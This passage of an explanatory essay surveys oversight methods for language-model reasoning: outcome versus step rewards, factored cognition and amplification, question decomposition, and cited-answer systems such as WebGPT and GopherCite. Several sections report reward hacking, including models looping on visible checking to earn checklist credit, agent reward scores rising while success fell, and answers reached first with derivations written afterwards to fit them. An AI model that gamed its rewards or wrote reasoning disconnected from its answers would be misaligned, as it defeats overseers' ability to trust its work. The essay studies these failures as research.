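Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 follow the format. Then A is +1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. A false step in a right attempt is reinforced as much as a true one. The method can still work because true steps lead to right answers more often, so over many attempts training raises their probability more than it lowers it. R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million attempts.

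DeepSeek's model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy during training on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Its reasoning grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had trained it on examples of this. It answered 95.9% of the 500 MATH problems correctly with a single attempt at each, while OpenAI's process reward model (PRM) had reached 78.2% by choosing among 1,860 attempts. The comparison is not controlled, because DeepSeek started from a newer model whose pretraining data included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. But the result shows that step labels were not necessary for very strong performance.

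DeepSeek gave three reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks. They were vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model being trained earns reward without doing the task better. Retraining them took a lot of computing, and they complicated training. These reasons apply to ORMs as well as PRMs, so DeepSeek was mainly choosing to compute rewards with a program rather than a learned model.

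*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek tried PRMs early on and gave up on them, partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek credits two people with showing that outcome rewards produce long reasoning, and one of them, Peiyi Wang, had worked on Math-Shepherd as an intern there.

Outcome-only training needs a reliable way to check answers. For tasks such as writing, DeepSeek still used learned reward models when it trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The forecast by Reppert and colleagues therefore held up best where a program can check the result. Persuasive writing does not affect a program that compares two numbers, so a model has less opportunity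 to deceive its judge in those tasks, although it can still reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

### Whether outcome labels contain enough information

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that outcome labels are not always much harder to learn from than step-level labels, even though they leave the model to work out which steps mattered.

Their method turns outcome labels into step labels. Take n solutions for which only the total reward is known, and fit a function that gives each step a reward, so that the rewards in each solution add up to its total as closely as possible. For a new model π, let J(π) be the average reward it really earns and Ĵ(π) the average that the fitted function predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

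|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps in a solution and |R| is the number of reward functions considered. C measures how well the data cover the new model's behaviour. It is the largest ratio, over all steps and situations, of how often π takes a step to how often the model that produced the data took it. The error shrinks as n grows, and having only outcome labels increases it by at most a factor that is a power of H.

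C compares the new and old models on single steps, not whole solutions. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and at each one the new model is twice as likely as the old one to make the right choice. Then C is 2, but the new model is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely to produce the whole correct solution. If the error depended on the ratio for whole solutions, the amount of data needed would grow exponentially with the length of the solution.

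The proof assumes that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, and that the data already exist and cover the steps the new model will take. Coverage is a serious problem for language models because, when each token counts as a step, the "situation" is all the text written so far, which two different solutions almost never share. The single-step ratio then becomes essentially the ratio for whole solutions, as the paper acknowledges when discussing a related training method. The theorem shows that outcome labels are not inherently much worse than step labels, but gives little assurance about an ordinary chain of thought.

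Another result in the paper applies directly to labels from continuations. Let v₀ be the chance of reaching the right answer before the first step, and vₜ the chance after step t. Rewarding each step with vₜ can train the wrong behaviour. The paper gives an example in which the resulting model falls short of the best possible reward by at least a third, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewarding the change, vₜ − vₜ₋₁, avoids this problem. The changes in a solution with T steps add up to v_T − v₀, where v_T is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since v₀ is the same for every attempt at a problem, the total ranks attempts exactly as an outcome reward would. This step reward may speed up learning, but it does no more than an outcome reward to favour sound steps over steps that lead to the right answer by luck.

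Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* that outcome rewards favour shortcuts, such as a pattern in the wording that happens to predict the answer, because shortcuts are easier to learn than reasoning. They argue that step rewards would exclude these shortcuts. But their proof assumes that a model using a shortcut cannot produce valid steps. This is a strong assumption, because models can guess an answer and then write a derivation to fit it.

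### Learning to check steps from outcomes alone

DeepMind's outcome reward model had matched human step labels better than it matched its own training labels. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) took this effect much further in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their verifier reads a solution, writes its own reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then judges whether the whole solution is correct. The reward is 1 if that verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels are not rewarded directly, but a verifier that finds the wrong step is more likely to give the right verdict.

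The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on only 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, and its ProcessBench score rose from 63.8 to 77.7. A process reward model built from the same model with labels from continuations scored 61.7. A version designed for longer reasoning improved from 60.3 to 85.2. It outscored GPT-5.4-Instruct, which got 79.4 as a judge without special training, but not OpenAI's older o1-mini, which got 87.9.

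Fan and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much the verifier's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about steps ≥ H(D | R) − H(error) − H(D | Y, R)

H measures uncertainty in bits. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D before the verifier starts to reason, H(error) is the uncertainty corresponding to its error rate, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the correct step labels Y were known. Suppose half the solutions are right and the verifier cannot distinguish them before it reasons, so H(D | R) is 1 bit. If its verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, H(error) is 0.47 bits. In mathematics, knowing which steps are valid nearly determines the outcome, leaving perhaps 0.1 bits of uncertainty, so the reasoning must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits about the steps. If 0.6 bits remained instead, the bound would be negative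 and guarantee nothing.

This fits the team's weaker results on agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. An agent can make a mistake that does not affect the result, so steps and outcomes are less closely linked. For the longer-reasoning model, accuracy at finding the first mistake rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

Written reasoning seems to help a PRM judge steps. PRIME also learns step scores from outcome labels, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits it with reducing reward hacking by updating the PRM during training. But PRIME's kind of PRM gives scores without writing out any checks. When Fan and colleagues trained one from their 4-billion-parameter model, it scored only 41.5 on ProcessBench, even with 197,000 training solutions.

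### Where step rewards help and where models exploit them

Step rewards can help a weak model that rarely gets a whole problem right. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school problems. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution. Trained with this reward alone, the model solved 63.7% of the test problems, compared with 53.8% when only the final answer was rewarded.

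A plausible reason for such a large gap is that a step reward can distinguish a nearly right attempt from a hopeless one even when every attempt fails. The model made five attempts at each question. If it succeeds one time in ten, all five fail 59% of the time, and a reward for final answers then gives it nothing to learn from.

The reasoning got worse, however. On a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% for the outcome-rewarded model. These figures come from the paper's own table, although its abstract states the opposite. The step-rewarded model also wrote the longest solutions, often repeating itself, despite a length penalty. A mixture of 90% step reward and 10% outcome reward did better overall, with 61.1% of problems solved and 60% of the sampled solutions sound. The sample is small, but rewarding steps clearly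 did not automatically produce better reasoning.

Step-level rewards can benefit larger models too. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often outcome rewards credit the wrong steps. They had a language model judge every step in 1,000 solutions by an 8-billion-parameter model. In solutions with a right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of these solutions contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct, but outcome rewards would still have penalised them.

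To correct this, the team had GPT-5 write a checklist for each of 16,000 problems by comparing correct and flawed solutions. During training, a judge model decided which items a solution met and which step each item concerned. The algorithm compared each step's score with the scores for the same step in other attempts and, for that step's tokens only, added the result to the usual outcome reward.

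Rewarding individual steps raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 3.57 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with giving the whole solution a single checklist score. On AIME 2025, the share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong step rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. The gain in accuracy is fairly convincing because a program can check the answers. The improvement in the steps is less certain because training had rewarded the generator for steps that a model rated highly.

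The single checklist score had also led to reward hacking. Because the checklists gave credit for visible checking, the model repeatedly rewrote and rechecked its steps in 48.1% of its attempts on AIME 2025, often without finishing. Scoring each step separately reduced this to 26.5%.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar failure with a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts at agent tasks. As the agent trained on the PRM's scores, the step reward kept rising, but the success rate peaked and then fell. Several PRMs trained on different parts of the data did not solve the problem, because all their scores rose together. These failures support DeepSeek's caution about learned judges. Xie and colleagues' gains suggest that step rewards are safest as a limited addition to a reward that a program can check.

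### What oversight lost and kept

Some methods still called "process supervision" replaced human labellers with automatic labels, scoring each step by whether continuations from it reached the right answer. Outcome-only training removed the step labels as well. With either approach, a model can now be rewarded without anyone endorsing its reasoning.

R1-Zero still writes down its steps, and DeepSeek's format reward trained it to put them in a marked section. But nothing in its reward required the steps to be readable, and they sometimes mixed English and Chinese. When DeepSeek trained R1, the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. The harmlessness reward model scored the reasoning too, so training put some pressure on what R1 wrote there.

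People can also check a model's steps after training, and Fan and colleagues have made this much cheaper. A developer could run their verifier on a finished model's solutions to find trace errors without paying anyone to label steps. However, the verifier learns from outcome labels, so it is easiest to build for tasks where a program can already check the answer. The long-range forecasts that worried Reppert and colleagues may have no outcome label for years, and anyone who has to act on a forecast before then still needs to judge the reasoning behind it.

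## Splitting a task into parts that can each be checked

A person who cannot judge a long-range forecast as a whole may still be able to check one of the estimates or sources behind it. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a way to do all difficult thinking in small, mostly independent pieces like these. Ought considers this a precondition for supervising a language model's reasoning.

Experiments have found that splitting a task can help or hurt performance. A model makes fewer mistakes on a small task than on a large one. But splitting adds steps that can go wrong, and whoever works on one part may lack information from another.

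### Training a model on the combined work of its copies

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, a method that uses decomposition to train a model on questions that no person can answer or judge alone. A person, H, receives a question and asks a model, X, several subquestions. H uses X's answers to answer the original question. X then trains to predict H's final answer, and H repeats the process with the improved X.

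At first X answers at random, so H can only answer easy questions, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then leave the easy parts of a slightly harder question to X, and X learns to answer the harder question directly. For this to work, H and several copies of X together only have to do slightly better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues say ten copies doing 10% better than one would be enough.

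One of their tests used a permutation σ, a rule that rearranges the numbers from 1 to 64. The question was where a number x ends up after applying the rule k times. An even number of applications splits neatly in half:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

To find σ¹⁶(x), H asks X for y = σ⁸(x) and then for σ⁸(y). X then learns to give σ¹⁶(x) directly, so H can find σ³²(x) the same way.

Across five tasks of this kind, X learned nearly as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of splitting, because H needs several right answers from X to produce one right answer.

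On these tasks, amplification had a modest alignment tax because it needed somewhat more computing than training on correct answers. That comparison doesn't apply to the tasks amplification is meant for, which have no correct answers to train on. However, in the experiment a short program took the place of the human, H, and split each problem in a way already known to work. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that people can divide real problems, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge.

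The trained model, X, also doesn't keep the decomposition. It answers directly, possibly by a very different method, so a supervisor has no subquestions to read. Christiano and colleagues consider this flexibility important because solving the parts of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole.

### Keeping the parts visible

Ought (2018) set out to learn whether people could answer difficult questions by dividing the work among individuals "who don't know the big picture". Because the workers are isolated, they must write down everything they pass on, and a supervisor can read it.

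Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun's 2022 essay for Ought, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, argues that splitting a task into parts that can each be checked could also make AI more capable at tasks with slow feedback. Developers can easily collect data on which videos keep people watching, but they would have to wait decades for data on the long-term effects of a vaccine. If they can split the long task into short ones, people can demonstrate and judge those now.

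Suppose someone wants to know whether to take iron supplements. A system could search for studies and judge whether each one addresses the question, has participants similar to the person asking, was a randomised trial and has an acceptable risk of bias. It would discard the studies that fail and summarise the rest. If none were left, it would broaden the question and search again. A person can check each of these judgements without knowing whether the supplements worked.

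### Finding the placebo in a medical trial

Reppert and colleagues built systems like this for Elicit, Ought's research assistant. One had to determine from a report of a randomised trial whether the trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. In the existing version, a small model ranked the paragraphs by relevance, and a larger one answered from the top paragraph alone. It was right about whether there was a placebo in 34 of 48 papers and described the placebo correctly in 5 of 20.

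The program recorded what each part had produced, so the developers could look up where it had gone wrong. All 14 misclassified trials had in fact used a placebo. Each time, the program had picked a paragraph that did not make this clear, and in ten cases it had found no evidence of a placebo at all. The developers wrote a longer procedure:

1. Rank the paragraphs and use the most relevant ones to list the trial's arms, the groups that received different treatments.
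2. Describe each arm and judge whether any of them looks like a placebo.
3. If one does, ask whether participants could tell which arm they were in, since a placebo that people recognise is not really a placebo.
4. Separately, go through the paper and ask of each paragraph whether it indicates that there was a placebo.
5. Combine the answers from the paragraphs, then combine the result with the answer from the arms.

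To describe the placebo, the new program read several highly ranked paragraphs together. It classified 47 of the 48 trials correctly (98%) and described 13 of the 20 placebos (65%). Filling the model's prompt with the text of the paper scored 69% on classification and 30% on description.

The records also showed that the first three steps, which the developers had modelled on their own reasoning, contributed almost nothing. Whenever the model found an arm that looked like a placebo, it also judged that participants might recognise it, and concluded that the matter was unclear. Nearly all the improvement in classification came from asking the model about every paragraph. A simple program that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" classified 45 of the 48 trials correctly, so the rise from 71% to 98% mostly reflects a weak starting point. The keyword program described only 2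 of the 20 placebos, so the result on descriptions is better evidence for decomposition, although 20 papers is a small test.

A second task was to report how well participants in each arm followed the treatment. Accuracy rose from 53% to 70%, but only 56 of the 135 arms had any such information in the paper, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 59%. The old version had missed available information 51 times, always because it chose the wrong paragraph. Given the right passage, the same model reached 77%. On a third task, answering questions about language-processing papers, accuracy rose from 38% to 69%.

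These gains came partly from the program's separate, readable parts, which also help a supervisor. The developers could find the part that was failing and repair it. However, they had the correct answers throughout, so the study shows that checkable parts help people improve a program but provides little evidence about whether they help people judge an answer that nobody can verify.

### Experiments with people

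In late 2018, researchers working with Ought tested how well people could share a problem that none of them had time to finish. They recruited 103 programmers for a relay on mathematical programming problems that would take one person 20 to 90 minutes. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. The players spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

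Players spent much of their time reading. Some opened ten pages of notes with no clear next step and needed their whole turn to catch up. On one problem, 41 players took a turn, and a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end because nobody had time to find it. Players made better progress when someone had left them a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

The relay was probably less efficient than working alone, but the researchers did not run a proper comparison. The players were new to the format, and most problems had too few players to have much chance of being solved. The relay also passed work from one player to the next, whereas factored cognition usually divides a question into a tree of subquestions.

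Ought (2020) tested an argument tree on a more controlled task. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations to rebut them. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

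On 49 claims, about half of them true, judges who saw only the claim reached 55% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 65% when judges also saw quotations, and to 69% when they saw subclaims as well. These figures overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the results. Three other settings for the largest trees gave 67%, 59% and 55%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, and the experiment could not establish whether adding subclaims had helped.

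Some failures came from splitting the task. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made it fairly clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but that evidence was too scattered to fit into a short quotation. A true claim could fail for the same reason, since a reviewer might spend two paragraphs showing that a film is innovative without saying so in any one sentence.

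### Whether hard problems can be divided

Sceptics of factored cognition expected results like these. They argue that companies still divide intellectual work badly, despite having had strong financial reasons to learn how. When an engineering team designs a complicated device, the best solution to a problem with the laser may be to change the software, or to discover that the customer needs something slightly different. Somebody has to understand the laser, the software and the customer to notice this. Ten engineers can develop that understanding by constantly explaining things to one another, but a hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each could not.

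The sceptics accept that some work divides well, as it does in factories and markets. But they argue that a general method of oversight has to divide nearly every hard problem, including all its subproblems, and that one part that can't be divided can prevent the method from working on the whole problem.

Christiano and colleagues reply that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees, because they have no careers or conflicting interests to manage and can work one after another on a task that people would have to do in parallel. Other defenders add that developers can work out a good procedure once and use it for every copy, whereas a company has to train each new employee. Sceptics answer that people who share a goal still struggle to find out what their colleagues know. They also worry that in a very large tree, persuasive mistakes would move up more easily than dull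 corrections.

The replies deal with politics and training better than with missing context. A copy of a model that has seen only three sentences of a film review is as short of context as a person who has seen the same three. Developers could give every copy the whole review, which a model can read in seconds, and this would remove much of the difficulty that slowed people down. But the copies would then no longer work in isolation, which made their reasoning easy to follow.

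### Summarising books from the bottom up

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI chose a task that splits more easily. They trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, although it could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut the book into sections, and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time on the first level, and continued until one summary covered the book. The researchers also gave it summaries of what came just before, to reduce the loss of context.

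People wrote sample summaries and compared the model's attempts at individual points in this tree. They needed to read only the passage or lower-level summaries being summarized. Without the splitting, they would have had to read the whole book for each judgement, which Wu and colleagues estimate would have cost more than 50 times as much. Anyone who doubted a fact in the final summary could also trace it down the tree to the original text.

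The system set a new record on BookSum, a test of book summarisation, and about 5% of its summaries matched the quality of human ones. The rest were plausible but often left out important details or missed the wider context. In its summary of Barack Obama's memoir, a version trained only to imitate human summaries included two sentences about a woman called Laura and her breast cancer. A model that works only from summaries has trouble recognising when a detail that looks important in its own section matters little to the book.

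Splitting the task clearly made GPT-3 more capable, because it could not read a novel any other way. Later models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need splitting for that. Splitting still saves people reading time, as long as the lower-level summaries are reliable.

### More faithful reasoning at some cost in accuracy

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, directly measured the benefits and drawbacks of isolating the parts of a task. They gave one of Anthropic's models 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four tests and compared ordinary chain of thought with two ways of splitting each question.

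A model might be asked whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. In "chain-of-thought decomposition", the model writes subquestions about how many members each band had and answers them as it goes, all in one text. In "factored decomposition", the model writes the subquestions first, and a fresh copy answers each one without seeing the original question. The model may then write further subquestions using those answers. Finally, the model receives the original question again, along with all the subquestions and answers.

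The researchers then tested whether the model's answer depended on its written reasoning. They inserted mistakes into the reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed. They also put misleading cues into the prompt, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and measured how far accuracy fell.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by inserted mistakes | Change in accuracy with misleading cues |
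|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, no written reasoning | 79.7% | – | −10.5 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

With ordinary chain of thought, the model usually gave the same answer even when its reasoning contained a mistake, so the answer did not depend much on the text. With factored decomposition, it changed its answer more than three times as often. Misleading cues also hurt it much less, probably because the copies that answered the subquestions did not receive them. Chain-of-thought decomposition kept almost all the accuracy, but the cues hurt it more than they hurt ordinary chain of thought. Since the question-and-answer format alone did not protect the model, the protection seems to have come from answering the subquestions in isolation.

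Factored decomposition was 2.1 points more accurate than answering without written reasoning, but 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. Chain of thought also takes less compute and was already the usual method. The gain in faithfulness on the inserted-mistake test is hard to interpret, because a model that ignores the mistake may have noticed it and worked out the right answer anyway, which is often what a user would want. The result with misleading cues does not have this problem, so it is stronger evidence that isolation made the reasoning more faithful.

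### How errors build up over many steps

Other researchers split tasks only to get better answers. In least-to-most prompting (2022), a model breaks a hard problem into easier ones and solves them in order, with earlier answers available for later ones. More recent systems let a model write code that passes parts of a long input to copies of itself, so the model decides how to split the input, whereas Wu and colleagues fixed the split in advance.

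After solving the parts, the model still has to put them together. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Press and others in which models got about 40% of the full questions wrong even when they answered every subquestion correctly. Having the model ask and answer the subquestions explicitly reduced this gap.

Long tasks have the most to gain from more reliable steps. If each of n steps fails with probability e, the failures are independent and any failure ruins the result, the chance of success is

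P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With fifty steps and a 2% error rate per step, the probability P that every step is correct is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. Cutting the error rate to 0.2% raises P to 90%. Splitting the task more finely can lower the error rate by making each step easier, but it also adds steps. If reaching 0.2% takes 500 steps instead of 50, P is 37%, barely above the original 36%.

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a model misunderstands 2% of problems and gets every step of those wrong, but makes no mistakes on the rest. Its average error rate per step is still 2%, but it completes 98% of the problems rather than the 36% the formula gives. The formula also underestimates the completion rate when a model notices and corrects its mistakes.

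*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) tests small steps on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes at least 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that got 0.2% of moves wrong would make about 2,100 mistakes, so the researchers sampled several answers for each move and chose among them by vote.

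Under a simple rule, the first answer to receive three votes wins. If each vote is wrong with probability q and right with probability p = 1 − q, and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the wrong move wins with probability

q³ × (1 + 3p + 6p²)

The three terms cover the cases where the right move has zero, one or two votes when the wrong move gets its third. For q = 0.002, the chance that the wrong move wins the vote is about 8 in 100 million, which would give a 92% chance of completing all the moves without an error. The researchers' system completed the puzzle without an error, and also succeeded with this simpler kind of vote.

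Voting depends on errors being independent much more than the basic formula does. If a model misreads a position the same way every time, extra votes only make the wrong move more certain to win. In the experiment, the number of undecided moves fell steadily after the first three rounds, but a few moves took many more rounds than the rest, which suggests that the model found some positions much harder than others. Its errors were still varied enough for the right move to win every time.

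The puzzle is also close to ideal for splitting into parts. A known rule gives the next move, the position of the disks contains all the information each copy of the model needs, and a program can check whether a move is legal. The film reviews had none of these advantages. If several copies had judged the "kids" and "brats" from the same short quotations, they could easily have all given the same wrong answer.

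## Answering from web pages and citing them

Voting among copies of a model cannot correct a falsehood that every copy has learned, and by 2021 language models had learned many from the web. OpenAI built WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and quoted its sources, to make answers more truthful and easier to check. Its answers were clearly better than GPT-3's, partly because it could look things up, which also helps systems built without oversight in mind. Human feedback also improved the answers, and the quotations made that feedback easier to give.

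### Common falsehoods and uncheckable answers

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. A model trained to predict web text tends to repeat falsehoods that are common on the web, which Lin et al. call imitative falsehoods. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model replied that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest replied only, "You smash a mirror."

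An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The researchers scored separately whether an answer was informative. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers 58% of the time, but answers that were both truthful and informative only 21% of the time. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87%.

Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. When the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, which suggests that the misconceptions, not the form of the questions, caused the errors. The test exaggerates how often GPT-3 was wrong in normal use, because when the researchers chose 437 of the questions, they threw out those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly.

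Long answers were also hard for raters to check. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), Krishna, Roy and Iyyer interviewed people who had judged paragraph-long answers to questions from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. Most of these judges were computer science graduate students, and they struggled with topics such as history and biology even though they could use Wikipedia. They found partly correct answers especially hard to judge.

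### How WebGPT searches and quotes

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser. At each turn, the model received a summary containing the question, the passages it had quoted so far, its past actions and the visible part of the current page. It then wrote a command to search with Bing, follow a link, scroll, find text on the page, go back, quote a passage or stop. The summary was its only memory of what it had done.

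One question was how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. The example session shows a search for "how to train crows to bring you gifts", a click on a result, and a quotation stating that crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans.

The quote command worked only if the passage appeared on the page. The program then saved the passage with the page's title and web domain. When browsing ended, the model received the question and the saved quotations, and wrote an answer that cited them by number. The browser blocked Reddit, Quora, and any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question or its reference answer, so that the model could not copy an existing answer.

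### Learning from demonstrations and preferences

GPT-3 had not been trained on these commands, so contractors first demonstrated how to use them. They answered about 6,000 questions, nearly all from ELI5, in a graphical version of the browser, spending about 15 minutes on each question. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate the contractors' actions.

Next, contractors compared about 21,500 pairs of answers written by models. For each answer, the full procedure was to rate how trustworthy its sources were, mark how well the sources supported each claim, and then choose the better answer overall. The contractors did no research of their own. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. The team used only the overall choices to train a reward model, which gave each answer a score r such that

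P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of winning the comparison.

The team used the reward model for best-of-N selection and for reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the imitation-trained model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. They preferred the answers of the model trained with reinforcement learning to those same single answers 58% of the time, and combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-64 alone. Nakano and colleagues suggest that 64 attempts let the system visit many more websites and choose with hindsight, and that reinforcement learning exploits the reward model's mistakes more easily. Best-of-64 takes much more computation to run, since every question needs 64 browsing sessions.

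### How good the answers were

On new ELI5 questions, raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. A model that only imitates people would not normally be expected to beat them, so the feedback had probably taught it something beyond imitation. But the two sets of answers were about equally accurate, so the advantage must have come mostly from other qualities.

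Raters also preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test the team removed the citations and hired new contractors, who received only brief instructions. An earlier system by Krishna and colleagues, which also retrieved documents, had won only 23% of such comparisons, although it used much less computing. Nakano and colleagues put less weight on the Reddit result than on the comparison with demonstrators, because many ELI5 questions get only a few low-effort replies, the two kinds of answer differed noticeably in style, and facts are difficult to check without references.

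On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. The second figure is more impressive because GPT-3, when prompted to be truthful, answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, whereas WebGPT almost always tried to answer. The share of answers that were both true and informative also rose with model size for WebGPT, but not for GPT-3.

WebGPT was still far behind people, partly because it sometimes quoted unreliable sources. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of something and make a wish, it replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues suspect training on ELI5 had not prepared it for questions designed to draw out misconceptions. It also tended to accept what a question assumed. In a test on 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, questions such as "Why did the government fake the moon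 landing?" seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often than neutral ones, but the test had too few questions to be sure.

### Access to information or better feedback

The main differences between WebGPT and GPT-3 were that WebGPT could look things up and had learned from raters who could check its claims against quotations. If the gain came only from looking things up, it provides little evidence about whether oversight improves performance.

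The clearest evidence on web access comes from TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. The team trained GPT-3 to answer them either on its own or with the output of a WebGPT model trained only to imitate people. The output raised accuracy from 58.7% to 69.5%. This setup used no reward model or rater comparisons, so better feedback cannot explain the improvement.

Systems built purely for accuracy made similar use of retrieval. REALM and RAG, two well-known examples from 2020, turn the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and favour passages whose embeddings match the question's:

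P(passage | question) ∝ exp(embedding of passage · embedding of question)

The model then answers using the retrieved passages. Another retrieval system, UnitedQA, scored 70.5% on TriviaQA, about the same as GPT-3 with WebGPT's help. UnitedQA used far less computing, although it had trained on far more TriviaQA questions. So for short factual questions, developers could get the benefit of retrieval without asking anyone to check citations.

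The results for best-of-64 and reinforcement learning are evidence about the effect of feedback. The imitation-trained model and the demonstrators already had the browser, so access to it cannot by itself explain why the system outperformed both. The difference came from the preferences of raters, who had references to help them judge the answers. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) points out that Krishna and colleagues' raters did not have references.

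Nakano and colleagues give good reasons to think that references improved the feedback. Judging whether a passage supports a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true, and clear instructions for it are easier to write, so raters should agree more often. Their raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. But the team never trained a second reward model on judgements made without references, so nobody knows how much less the raters would have agreed or how much worse the answers would have been. Each component's contribution to the TruthfulQA gain is even harder to determine, because the tested system combined web access, Bing's filtering of sources, imitation and feedback.

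Jacob Hilton, one of the project's leaders, writes in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* that retrieval "opened the door" to judging accuracy through references. By his account, a new capability made better oversight possible, whereas in OpenAI's later work on step labels, better oversight produced the more accurate system.

### GopherCite and the option to decline

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar DeepMind system called GopherCite, built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. A program sent the user's question to Google and gave the model long extracts from the results, so the model did not browse. The model then wrote an answer with one supporting quotation. While the model was quoting, the program restricted its output to text that matched the source word for word.

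Raters marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show it was true. A reward model trained on about 33,000 rated pairs then chose among as many as 64 answers. On 115 short factual questions, the chosen answers were both plausible and supported 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a single answer from the same model. On 121 ELI5 questions, the best version reached 67%. The single answers were based on the same search results, so this is further evidence that feedback helps when access to sources stays the same. However, the reward model was trained to predict the same judgements that the test measured.

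The system could also reply "I don't know" when the reward model's score fell below a chosen threshold. When it declined about 30% of the questions, the share of good answers among the rest rose to 90% on the factual questions and 80% on ELI5. For comparison, human-written answers with evidence scored 83.5% on the full set of factual questions. A developer could make the system more or less cautious by changing the threshold, without retraining it. WebGPT had no such setting, although it had learned from some demonstrations in which people avoided answering.

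Raters preferred GopherCite's answers to top Reddit answers only 43% of the time. This doesn't mean GopherCite was worse than WebGPT, because Menick and colleagues used only questions whose best Reddit answer linked to a source, which made the competing answers stronger. They also left the evidence in GopherCite's answers.

### Supported answers that are false

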